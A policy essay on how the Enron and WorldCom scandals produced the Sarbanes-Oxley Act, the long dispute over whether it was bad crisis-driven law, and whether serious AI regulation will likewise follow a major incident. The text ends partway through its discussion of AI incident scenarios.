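# The Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron as a precedent for AI regulation after a major incident

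## How the Enron and WorldCom scandals produced the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a United States law of July 2002 on corporate accounting, auditing and executives' responsibility for financial reports. It is named after Senator Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, and Representative Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican. Congress passed it almost unanimously after accounting frauds at Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telecommunications company. The episode is relevant to debates about whether lawmakers who had resisted strong AI regulation would pass it quickly if an AI system caused a serious and visible accident. It also raises the worry that a law written in a crisis may be a bad one.

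### The frauds

Companies that sell shares to the American public must publish financial statements, and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, must check them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency created in the 1930s, enforces these rules. Investors have little other information to rely on, so the system depends on auditors being willing to contradict the companies that pay them.

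Enron was the seventh-largest US corporation by revenue in 2000, according to Anderson's *Enron* (2002), a chronology for Congress's research service. Part of its apparent strength came from partnerships that it treated as separate businesses. The partnerships' debts and losses did not appear on Enron's balance sheet, even where Enron had guaranteed to cover them if the partnership could not. Enron's chief financial officer ran some of these partnerships with the board's approval, and they profited at Enron's expense. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) that the directors had knowingly allowed billions of dollars of off-the-books activity. Enron had mentioned the partnerships in its filings, but the board's investigators later called the language "obtuse", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Internal Report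 Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

The arrangement began to fail publicly on 16 October 2001. That day's press release from Enron (2001) opened with favourable figures for "recurring" earnings. Further down, it reported $1.01 billion in charges and a net loss of $618 million for the quarter. Some of the charges came from closing out what the release called "structured finance arrangements with a previously disclosed entity". The SEC opened an inquiry. In November, Enron conceded that investors could not rely on its statements going back to 1997 and cut its past profits by nearly $600 million, according to the SEC Historical Society. A rescue merger failed, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Thousands of employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings.

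Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the country. Andersen also sold Enron consulting and internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work and risked losing that other business if it displeased Enron. In October 2001, as an SEC investigation approached, Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents. A Houston jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it closed its audit practice that August. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005, as Accounting Today's *Andersen Conviction Reversed* reported.

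WorldCom's fraud was much simpler than Enron's. The company paid other carriers to use their networks, and these "line costs" were ordinary expenses that should have been deducted from that year's profit. WorldCom instead recorded more than $3.8 billion of them as investments, which let it spread the cost over many years. The Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom* describes the scheme. The company, which Andersen had also audited, admitted it on 25 June 2002, and the SEC sued the next day. By WorldCom's own figures, the correction turned its reported profits for 2001 and the first quarter of 2002 into losses.

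### The bill in Congress

Congress answered Enron first with hearings. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, a hostile but detailed history by a Yale law professor, cites a Library of Congress list of more than forty, before ten committees. (The list runs from December 2001 to February 2003, so some of them came after the law.)

Oxley's House bill, introduced on 14 February 2002, was mild. It provided for a new body to oversee auditors but left its design to the SEC, and it added only two items to the list of services that auditors could not sell to their clients. The accounting profession supported it. A Democratic proposal to make executives certify their companies' accounts failed in committee by 29 to 30, and a stricter Democratic substitute lost on the floor by 202 to 219. The House passed Oxley's bill on 24 April by 334 to 90, after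 one day of debate. Many Democrats voted for it because, on Romano's reading, a vote against any reform would have been hard to explain in the coming election campaign.

The Senate, where Democrats had a majority of one, took longer and went further. Sarbanes chaired the Banking Committee, which held ten hearings in March. His draft put the new regulator's powers in the statute, along with a list of forbidden consulting services. It had stalled by late May, after members filed 123 amendments, 77 of them from Phil Gramm of Texas, the committee's senior Republican. Sarbanes postponed the committee's vote, and Gramm urged several dozen corporate lobbyists to keep up the pressure, according to National Journal's *Business Blitz Slows Enron Reforms* (2002).

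A compromise broke the deadlock in committee. Michael Enzi, a Republican and the only certified public accountant in the Senate, gave his support once Sarbanes agreed that up to two members of the regulator's five-person board could be accountants. Other Republicans followed Enzi. The committee approved the bill by 17 votes to 4 on 18 June, according to Sarbanes in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002). The fraud at WorldCom became known outside the company and its advisers a week later. Before then, Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, had hoped at best for a full Senate vote some time after the August recess, even with the committee's approval.

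After WorldCom's announcement, Daschle predicted eighty votes for the bill and moved it up to July. Debate opened on 8 July. Republican leaders, who had resisted the bill in committee, now wanted to move it quickly into negotiations with the House, where they hoped to soften it. Senators voted 91 to 2 on 12 July to limit debate and passed the bill 97 to 0 on 15 July. The next day the House, whose April bill had contained no new criminal penalties, approved a set of them by 391 to 28. The Los Angeles Times, in *House Approves Tough Business Reform Measure*, described "a kind of anti-corporate bidding war" between the parties.

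A conference committee of both chambers agreed on a common text on the evening of 24 July. According to Sarbanes, in the Congressional Record's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), every central provision closely followed the Senate version, so the Republican plan to win changes in the committee had failed. Both chambers passed the bill the next day, by 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. President George W. Bush signed the Act on 30 July.

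The Senate passed its bill on 15 July, before WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on the weekend of 20 and 21 July. Romano writes in a footnote that the Senate did not act until after the filing, which is incorrect. The disclosure of WorldCom's fraud, not the bankruptcy, got the bill to the floor, though the bankruptcy did add to the pressure on the conference committee.

### Would Enron alone have been enough?

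Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 287 days after Enron announced its loss. WorldCom made its disclosure on day 252, and everything from the start of the Senate debate to the signing took place in the remaining 35 days.

Most observers thought the WorldCom scandal led Congress to pass the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability* (2002), written a month after the signing, says the effort appeared to have slowed until WorldCom revived it. Senator Jon Corzine, a Democrat on the Banking Committee, said much the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress OKs Corporate Reforms* did too, though it also credited the falling stock market and reports of wrongdoing at other companies.

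Even without WorldCom, Enron would probably have brought some new oversight of auditors, though later and in a weaker form, perhaps through an SEC rule or something close to Oxley's bill. This is my best reconstruction, and the evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion. Enron had already led to a House bill with 334 votes behind it and a much tougher Senate bill with bipartisan support in committee. On 20 June the SEC had also proposed its own oversight board, under powers it already had. After the committee's vote, one press account quoted in Investment Executive's *U.S. Senate panel approves accounting oversight board* called new scrutiny of auditors "virtually certain" by the end of the year.

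The criminal penalties and the ban on loans to executives resulted mostly from the political mood in July. Sarbanes's committee had considered banning the loans but settled for requiring companies to disclose them. Then, in a speech on Wall Street on 9 July, Bush called on corporate boards to stop such loans, and three days later the Senate added a ban without debate or a roll-call vote.

### What the Act contains

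The Act applies only to companies registered with the SEC, of which Gramm counted 16,254. Its main provisions are these:

- A new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation under SEC supervision, registers, inspects and disciplines auditors. Fees on public companies pay for it.
- Auditors may not sell nine kinds of other service, such as bookkeeping or the design of financial information systems, to companies they audit (Section 201).
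- Every member of a company's audit committee, the group of directors that hires and pays the auditor, must be independent of the company (Section 301).
- The chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify the company's financial reports (Sections 302 and 906).
- Companies may not make personal loans to their directors and executive officers, with some exceptions (Section 402).
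- Management must assess the company's internal financial controls, meaning the procedures that keep its books accurate, and the outside auditor must attest to the assessment (Section 404).
- Employees who report fraud gain legal protection.
- Securities fraud and related offences carry heavier criminal penalties.

Congress focused mostly on the new regulator, the consulting ban and the criminal penalties. But as Bainbridge (2011) points out in *Dodd-Frank*, Section 404 later became the most contentious part of the law, chiefly because of its cost.

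### The conditions that held in 2002

Three terms from political science help analyze this history. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the agenda of the public and lawmakers. A policy window, John Kingdon's term, is the short period in which a proposal can pass because a problem has attention, a proposal is ready and the politics are favorable. A policy entrepreneur is a person who promotes a ready-made proposal and presents it as a solution to whatever problem has attention.

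Between Enron's collapse and WorldCom's admission in 2002, scandals broke at Adelphia, Global Crossing and Tyco, and Xerox paid the SEC a $10 million fine. This series of focusing events was harder to blame on a few dishonest executives than a single fraud would have been. Sarbanes could also point to a trend that predated Enron. Companies had corrected their published earnings 464 times in the three years to 2000, more than in the previous ten years combined. Television news covered the scandals heavily. Romano cites a count of 613 business stories on the main networks' evening news between January and July 2002, of which 471 concerned corporate scandals. There had been 52 such stories in the same months of 2001.

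Investors were losing money at the same time. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, reached its low on 23 July, the day before the conference committee finished, after losing more than a third of its value in a year. In Gallup's June poll, only 20% of Americans expressed a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business, down from 28% a year earlier. The two declines may be connected, since Romano finds that confidence in business tends to rise and fall with share prices. She also concludes that share prices fell before the Act because of how investors judged market fundamentals, not the bill. The cause of the fall hardly mattered politically. Senators cited the falling market on the floor as a reason to act, and all of the House and a third of the Senate faced elections in November.

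The groups that would normally have fought the bill were discredited or divided. Accountants had defeated a similar effort two years earlier, but the Andersen affair left them with little credibility. One trade newspaper wrote that their lobbying "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit". The Business Roundtable, which represents large corporations, supported the Senate bill, while the Chamber of Commerce, which had many small-business members, opposed it.

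Congress could also build on an existing agency and old proposals. The SEC already regulated public companies' disclosures and had a staff, though an overstretched one, so lawmakers could place the new board under it and leave much of the detailed rule-writing to it. Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC under President Clinton, had pushed for a broad ban on consulting by auditors in 2000 but had to settle for less after the profession won support in both parties. The profession's lawyer in that fight, Harvey Pitt, was chairman of the SEC by 2002. Levitt and his former chief accountant, Lynn Turner, now advised the Democrats who were drafting the bills. Romano calls Levitt a textbook policy entrepreneur, and the description fits, since he had expertise, connections and a finished proposal when senators suddenly needed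 one.

The academic literature lists the arrival of new officeholders after an election among the conditions under which new proposals often advance, but there was no such turnover between Enron's collapse and the vote. Republicans held the presidency and the House, while Democrats held the Senate. This split slowed the bill in the spring, but it also explains why a stronger version than Oxley's was ready when the WorldCom news broke.

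Besides accounting reform, the scandal helped advance campaign finance reform. In 2002, Enron's political donations prompted Congress to pass a campaign finance bill that had stalled before the scandal, although nobody had alleged that the donations had anything to do with the company's collapse.

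## Bubble laws and the dispute over whether Sarbanes-Oxley was bad law

Soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, critics argued that much of it had little to do with why Enron failed. Their dispute with the Act's defenders has lasted more than twenty years and is partly about whether a legislature can write good law in the months after a disaster.

### What a bubble law is

A bubble law is regulation that legislators pass after a boom ends in a crash. The term comes from *Bubble Laws* (2003), in which the law professor Larry Ribstein described a repeating cycle of "boom-bubble-bust-regulate". McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, explains the cycle partly by availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to recent and striking events. In a boom, investors and regulators forget the last crash, and governments loosen the rules. Governments tighten the rules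 again after the next crash, while it is still prominent in people's minds. McDonnell thinks it would be ideal to tighten rules during booms and loosen them after crashes.

John Coffee, a law professor on the other side of the dispute, points out that Ribstein and Bainbridge also use the term more narrowly, for federal laws that follow a crash and tend to displace state corporate law (reprinted in Blackman, *Regulating After Crises*, 2011). American states have traditionally decided how directors, managers and shareholders share power within a company, so some of the hostility to the Act concerns federalism and would remain even if Congress had spent five years on it.

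The usual examples are Britain's Bubble Act of 1720; the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which followed the crash of 1929; the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002; and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis of 2008. The Bubble Act fits badly. King George I signed it in June 1720, before the crash, and the South Sea Company's own directors had promoted it, according to *The South Sea Bubble (1720)*, an online history. They used it against smaller ventures that competed with them for investors' money. The three American cases do fit, but only the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was passed quickly. The first of the securities laws came more than three years after the 1929 crash, and Dodd-Frank took nearly two years.

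Crisis-driven laws are passed quickly in response to a disaster or scandal, with or without a market crash. They include bubble laws, but also laws such as the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Complaints about haste and poor information apply to all crisis-driven laws, but those about financial cycles and displaced state law do not.

### Romano's argument

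Romano's 2005 article is the best-known attack on the Act. Romano argues that many of its provisions were old proposals that their promoters presented as responses to Enron, although the proposals had "minimal or absolutely no relation" to the company's failure. Research that Congress could have consulted suggested that these proposals would not work. But Congress was legislating in an emergency, and the usual opponents were too weak to force a real argument. Nobody brought that research into the debate, and neither party followed up the few remarks that hinted at it.

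The claim about Enron is the weakest part of Romano's argument. She asserts it but says that her article will not analyze it. The history also partly contradicts her, since Andersen sold consulting to Enron while auditing it, which makes a ban on that practice relevant. A proposal's age is not a fault either, and Romano herself observes that successful reforms usually recombine ideas that have circulated for years. Her case therefore depends mostly on the research.

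Romano tests four mandates: fully independent audit committees, the ban on consulting by auditors, the ban on loans to executives, and executive certification of accounts. She sets aside the Act's requirement for more disclosure of off-balance-sheet transactions, because it falls within the traditional scope of federal securities law, and the PCAOB, because it regulates auditors and not the companies that issue shares. She also doesn't test the auditor's attestation under Section 404. These omissions are large because Enron hid its debts off its balance sheet and its auditor let it do so, so her critique leaves out the provisions most clearly aimed at Enron's failure. Her evidence covers only part of the Act, though the phrase "quack corporate governance" has often been applied to all of it.

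### The evidence on the four mandates

Romano (2005), in *Quack Corporate Governance*, a condensed version of the article for a policy magazine, gives her count of the studies.

Romano found sixteen studies of audit committees, four on company performance and twelve on misconduct in financial statements. Ten of the sixteen, including all four on performance, found that a completely independent committee made no difference, and one gave inconsistent results. A few studies suggested that having a financial expert on the committee mattered more than full independence, yet the Act only requires companies to disclose whether they have one. Romano suggests that the positive findings may be false positives, which a standard statistical test gives about 5% of the time when there is no real effect. But at that rate sixteen tests should produce about one false positive, and her count leaves up to five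 favorable studies. Her better explanation is that well-run companies may choose independent or expert directors, in which case the directors would not be the reason for the cleaner accounts.

Her case is strongest on the consulting ban, which also has the largest literature. Nineteen of 25 studies suggested that the ban was unnecessary. Fifteen found no link between consulting and audit quality, one found no link when the auditor was among the five largest firms, and three found that consulting improved audits. Of the other six, five found harm and one found it only under one version of its statistical model. The leading study that found harm, by Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson, measured audit quality by abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that is neither cash nor explained by the company's normal business. Later researchers refined its model in several ways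 and could not reproduce the result. Before Enron, an expert panel had examined actual audits and also found none that consulting had compromised.

Almost nobody had studied loans to executives before 2002, because state law had long allowed them without controversy. Romano relies on a single later study, which found that most of the loans helped executives buy their company's shares, and that executives did own more shares afterwards. Owning shares should give executives the same interests as other shareholders. She concludes that the ban was "self-evidently a public policy error". That is much too strong, because the increase in ownership was small compared with the size of the loans. Executives at Enron, WorldCom, Tyco and Adelphia had also borrowed heavily from their companies, in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars.

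Romano acknowledges that the evidence on certification is mixed. Shortly before the Act, the SEC had ordered the largest companies to certify their accounts, and two studies examined how share prices reacted. If certification gave investors new information, a company's share price should have moved when it certified early or missed the deadline. One study found no effect, while the other found that early certification raised the share prices of bank holding companies, whose finances are hard for outsiders to judge. Romano draws no firm conclusion and proposes making certification optional.

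She also concedes that much of this research did not exist when Congress voted. Only the findings on audit committees and consulting were available, so the charge that Congress ignored the evidence applies to two of the four mandates.

Other scholars disputed Romano's reading. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, questioned whether the received wisdom about the Act was sound. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, admits that Congress rushed and that the drafting was uneven, but maintains that the Act improved corporate governance. He attributes the ferocity of the attacks to a theory popular among legal academics, which treats a company as a web of private contracts that the state should leave alone. He says that definitive data did not yet exist on whether the benefits of particular provisions exceeded their costs. His defense is limited but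 fair. Romano's studies show that researchers had failed to find much benefit in the average company, but they are weaker evidence about the rare, enormous frauds that Congress was trying to prevent.

Romano also complains that Congress broke with a tradition in which federal law required companies to disclose their practices and left regulation of those practices to the states. In the passage that Blackman reprints, Coffee calls this a dubious generalization. A 1935 law forced pyramids of electricity and gas companies to break up, and a 1940 law required at least 40% of an investment company's directors to be disinterested.

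The economist Oliver Hart, who later won a Nobel prize, approached the law from theory. In *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley*, Hart (2009) treats a company's charter as a contract between its founders and its shareholders. The state therefore needs a reason to override their agreement, such as information that one side can hide from the other. Hart found that none of the standard reasons justified the rules on independent directors or the consulting ban. At most, he thought, the government should have made each company put such changes to a shareholder vote. He left certification and the PCAOB out of this judgment, and allowed that the threat of prison might make executives more careful.

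Hart still did not think the Act had failed. He believed public pressure on politicians was so strong that doing nothing "was not an option", and that the result may even have been a mild success. His position is more useful than either side's usual one because he judges the reasons for a law separately from its results.

### Reform after a crisis, or no reform

Romano's later essay "Regulating in the Dark", which Blackman excerpts at length, starts from a similar point about politics, that legislators will always act in a financial crisis even though nobody yet understands its causes, and that the American system then makes the law hard to change. She therefore proposes two safeguards for any financial law passed in a crisis. Congress and the regulators should have to reconsider it at a fixed later date, and regulators should be able to grant exemptions, which would let them test alternatives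 on a small scale.

Ribstein and his co-author Henry Butler wanted sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. They pointed to the Patriot Act, whose sunset clauses forced Congress to debate the act's most controversial powers again in a calmer atmosphere. Without such clauses, they argued, the result is a "one-way regulatory ratchet", because panics lead to new rules but no similar pressure builds for repeal once companies get used to the cost and stop fighting.

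Coffee accepts that reform follows crashes but draws the opposite lesson. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he argues that investors are numerous and scattered, and that each has too little at stake to lobby. Banks, accountants and executives are few, well organized and always paying attention, so they win in ordinary times. A crash makes investors angry enough to have political influence and gives politicians a reason to take up their cause. When public attention moves on, the lobbyists return and weaken the new law through delays, exemptions and poor enforcement. If Coffee is right, a Congress that refuses to legislate after a crash will not legislate at all. He criticizes Romano and her allies for holding a theory that "comes very close to asserting that democracy is bad for corporate efficiency".

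Levitt's consulting ban failed in 2000 but largely became law two years later, which supports Coffee on this point. Gerding's *Law, Bubbles, and Financial Regulation* (2013) describes the same weakness over three centuries of financial history: during booms, governments repeal rules, grant exemptions and enforce less, just as the risk of a crash is rising.

McDonnell compared three accounts of the cycle with the American record. In the first, the problem is overregulation after crises, and in the second it is deregulation during booms. In the third, mistakes occur in both periods, but the level of regulation is roughly correct over the long run. He prefers the third but grants that some cases support each one.

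The choice of remedy depends on this disagreement. For Ribstein, a sunset clause is a way to correct a law passed in a panic. On Coffee's account, it would give the best-organized lobby a fixed date to kill the law, when few voters were watching. This objection applies less to Romano's compulsory review, provided the law stays in force if Congress does nothing.

### Costs and benefits

John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They found that financial reporting appeared to have improved since 2002, but that the research did not firmly establish that the Act caused the improvement. Direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on small companies, though they declined over time. Coates and Srinivasan judged the research inconclusive on whether the Act had made society better off overall. Later work has not settled the question.

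The burden on small companies is the best-documented cost. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces government figures on audit fees from the years when the Act took effect. Fees rose from 0.07% to 0.13% of revenue for companies with a market value above $1 billion, and from 0.29% to 0.56% for those worth between $75 million and $250 million. The share roughly doubled for both groups, but the smaller companies were already paying about four times as large a share as the bigger ones.

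More recent figures come from *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and investigations for Congress. GAO looked at 96 companies between 2019 and 2023. Audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company first had to obtain the auditor's attestation under Section 404, and then generally leveled off. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all public companies. Audit fees also exclude what companies spend on their own staff time and software.

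Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, put the critics' present case to a House subcommittee. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), he argues that companies now design their controls to be easy for auditors to check, which does not necessarily make them effective. His best evidence is that between 2013 and 2022, only 8% to 26% of the control reports that preceded a material correction of a company's accounts had identified the relevant problem.

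Cunningham's argument from the number of corrections is weaker. Corrections peaked at 1,788 in 2006, and companies still made 479 in 2024, which he takes as a sign that the Act has not materially reduced errors. But a peak soon after auditors began checking controls could equally mean that they were finding old mistakes. Corrections have fallen by almost three-quarters since that peak, a larger drop than the fall of about two-fifths in the number of public companies since the Act, by his own figures. He also cites a study in which share prices fell by 13% to 15% during the Act's passage, but RAND describes the evidence from share prices as mixed. Returns were higher for the companies least affected by the Act in one study and for those most affected in another.

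Cunningham does credit the Act with some success against earnings management, the practice of choosing accounting methods to produce a desired profit. One study compared companies just above and just below the size at which the attestation becomes compulsory, and found fewer signs of manipulated profits among those that had to obtain it. This is better evidence than a comparison of large and small companies, because companies near the threshold are otherwise much alike.

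GAO's figures also suggest that the attestation does some good. GAO examined 100 companies that had corrected their accounts in 2022 and 2023. Among those exempt from the attestation, 73% reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. A 2013 GAO report also found that exempt companies corrected their accounts more often than non-exempt ones. The studies suggest that Section 404 has a modest benefit and a real cost, but they don't show which is larger.

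### What has happened to Section 404 and the PCAOB

Oxley later said he would have "initially had more of a scaled-down provision" for smaller companies (Quick, 2012, *Mike Oxley on Sarbox*). He recalled "white-hot pressure" from a furious public in 2002, but he defended the Act as a whole and said it had brought investors back to the market. As evidence, he cited the rise in companies' market value since the day Bush signed it. That starting date favors the Act, because share prices had hit a low point a week earlier.

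Ribstein and Butler had cited Oxley's earlier doubt that Congress would revisit the issue, even for small companies, as a sign of the ratchet. But Congress did revisit it. The SEC repeatedly postponed the attestation requirement for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them in the Dodd-Frank Act, which Bainbridge and other critics regard as the next bubble law after Sarbanes-Oxley. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with low revenues. Managers of all public companies must still assess their companies' controls, but by 2025 most companies no longer needed an auditor to attest to the assessment.

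In May 2026, the SEC proposed a far larger exemption in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*. Only "large accelerated filers" would still need the attestation, and the threshold for that category would rise from $700 million to $2 billion of publicly held shares, according to Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. The SEC hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to list their shares. The companies still fully covered would be only 19.2% of those filing on domestic forms but account for 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*.

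Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects in a letter to the SEC that the rules are meant to protect investors in each company, not the market as a whole. He estimates that about 1,600 companies would stop obtaining the attestation, a cut of 58%. Some are very large. GE Vernova, an energy company with about 75,000 employees and $144 billion of publicly held shares, would be exempt because it separated from General Electric too recently to meet a new five-year condition. Georgiev also doubts that Congress gave the SEC the power to exempt so many companies, and he calls the evidence that compliance costs keep companies from listing mixed at best. The plan was still a proposal at the end of October 2026.

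This history fits Coffee's prediction better than Ribstein's, at least for Section 404. It does not show that each exemption was a mistake, because Oxley and GAO both give reasons to think the original rule was too burdensome for small companies.

The PCAOB has survived, and it too is now loosening some of its rules. In June 2026 it proposed dropping several quality control requirements it had adopted for audit firms in 2024. One would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, also planned to overhaul audit firm inspections, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*. In August the board announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor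 advocate and other offices*. The SEC approved the amended quality control standard on 2 November, and it takes effect on 15 December, according to Bramwell (2026) in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

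## The argument that serious AI regulation will follow a major incident

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed only after a disaster, and many people who work on AI policy expect AI regulation to follow the same pattern. They call the incident they expect a warning shot, meaning one serious enough to alarm the public and governments, but not so serious that it is too late to respond. The forum essay *Warning Shots* states this expectation, which its author once held and now doubts: "We'll have some sort of warning shot and politicians will wake up."

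Some definitions build the political reaction into the term. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another forum post, calls a warning shot convincing if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. Under that definition, saying that regulation follows a convincing warning shot is nearly a tautology. A definition based on the event and the first alarm leaves open what legislatures do next. Even then, people will disagree about what counts, because the worst did not happen and some will dismiss a reported near-disaster as a bug that the company has since fixed.

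The argument has four premises:

1. Little serious regulation will pass before a major incident.
2. Such an incident will come while regulation can still help, and people will blame it on AI.
3. Legislatures act after incidents of this kind, as Congress did in 2002.
4. The law they pass will address the danger.

The prediction that a law will come requires only that an incident happens and that the legislature responds. Whether much can pass before an incident matters mainly to people deciding whether to campaign now or wait. But a useful law requires all of the last three premises to hold. Someone who gives each of them a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the three together only about a 34% chance.

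### Who makes the argument, and who cites Enron

Few people hold all four premises. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, comes closest to the view that little will happen before a crisis. It says rapid progress "may only become politically feasible" in a crisis, though it does not call one desirable. The paper is about binding international agreements, which are much harder to reach than national laws.

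Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that many industries, including drugs and aviation, accepted rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents. In 1937 the medicine elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the US then required drugs to be approved before sale. A crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956 led to much stricter aviation standards. One of their examples points the other way, since aircraft makers and airlines pressed for the federal aviation law of 1926 because they thought the industry could not grow without it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, draws its lessons from the industrial revolution.

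The forum essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* makes the boldest claim about legislatures. It bases the claim on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. But it also argues that an incident that would lead to such curtailment is unlikely, because an AI system able to cause one could probably also kill everyone.

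None of these authors bases the forecast on Enron. Writers on AI who do cite Enron mostly use it to make a point about auditors. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) cites it as a notorious failure of outside scrutiny and blames auditors who lacked independence and followed formulaic standards. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) says more bluntly that "whoever pays the checker owns the checker." Brundage and colleagues also cite Enron to make a point about auditors, and they want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the PCAOB. Tech Policy Press' *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron* suggests that AI companies hire outside evaluators. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) instead draws a lesson about credit rating agencies, which rated Enron highly right up to its bankruptcy.

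The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) takes the Act as a model. It argues that AI companies report their own safety results without independent checks or personal liability, much as companies reported their accounts before 2002. It makes a case for a particular law but does not predict that Congress will pass one. OCEG's *AI Lessons From Sarbanes-Oxley (SOX)*, written for compliance professionals, even treats AI as different from accounting because companies can still act before a major failure. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on what financial regulation can teach AI policy, also focuses on how to regulate, and argues that industry bodies can play only a narrow role. The comparison with the politics of 2002 is therefore much less developed than the comparison with accounting before the Act.

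### Will little pass before an incident?

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest counterexample. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and negotiators added duties for the most capable general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which surprised people but was not a disaster. The Act became law in 2024 and requires the companies behind these models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, although the scope of the duty is uncertain, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

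California followed in September 2025 with SB 53. It requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. By July 2026 New York and Illinois had passed laws of their own, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* lists alongside SB 53.

A defender of the premise can reply that these laws are not serious enough to count. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues found that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behavior by AI systems, while the EU's code of practice covers both fully. The reply is therefore somewhat convincing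 for American states but much less so for Europe. A defender who dismisses every new law as not serious also makes the premise impossible to refute.

The researcher Matthew Barnett rejected the premise soon after President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023. He expected governments to adopt broad safety rules by default as powerful systems spread, and to tighten them as the systems improved. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the US would adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. As evidence, he noted that the order, an international summit and many hearings had all come while AI was still doing little harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which weakens part of that evidence, but there is still time for the forecast to come true, and the state laws support it.

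Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* suggests why early action may be fragile. When a policy window opened in 2022, most of the truly harmful capabilities had not yet appeared, so lawmakers were trying to regulate technologies that did not exist. Early action is difficult in other fields too. Companies that make synthetic DNA can be asked to supply a dangerous virus, and almost everyone, including the industry, supports a law requiring them to screen orders. Yet *On using crises to shift political will for AI* reports that a bill to do this had sat in a congressional committee for more than seven months. The essay also discusses an exception, the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer before many people had felt any harm. It mostly credits the main industry lobby, which had found cheap substitutes. Frontier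 AI developers have no such substitute for more capable models.

The premise is therefore false as a general claim about regulation. It is still plausible in a narrower form: legislatures will rarely impose costly limits on AI development before a major incident.

### Will the incident come in time, and will people blame AI?

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, whose authors favor an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, lists the conditions an incident must meet to work as a warning shot. It must happen early enough, make a strong impression, come suddenly and surprise people. The public must connect it with AI and turn against further development. A policy must also be ready, with advocates in a position to promote it.

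If someone used an AI system to help start a pandemic, the harm would be sudden and terrible, but investigators might never establish what the AI had contributed. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen may carry no trace of the software used to design it. The AI company might not have kept the relevant conversations, and a careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts. Meanwhile, doctors and researchers would be using AI to fight the disease, which would give governments a reason to want more AI.

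Cyberattacks on infrastructure are easier to trace to AI, but people notice them only when they disrupt daily life. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, and few people outside the security profession remember it. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline damaged no equipment, yet it caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the southeastern United States. Even after an attack like that, people would most likely demand better AI defenses. Other harms grow too gradually to cause a shock. Police drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response.

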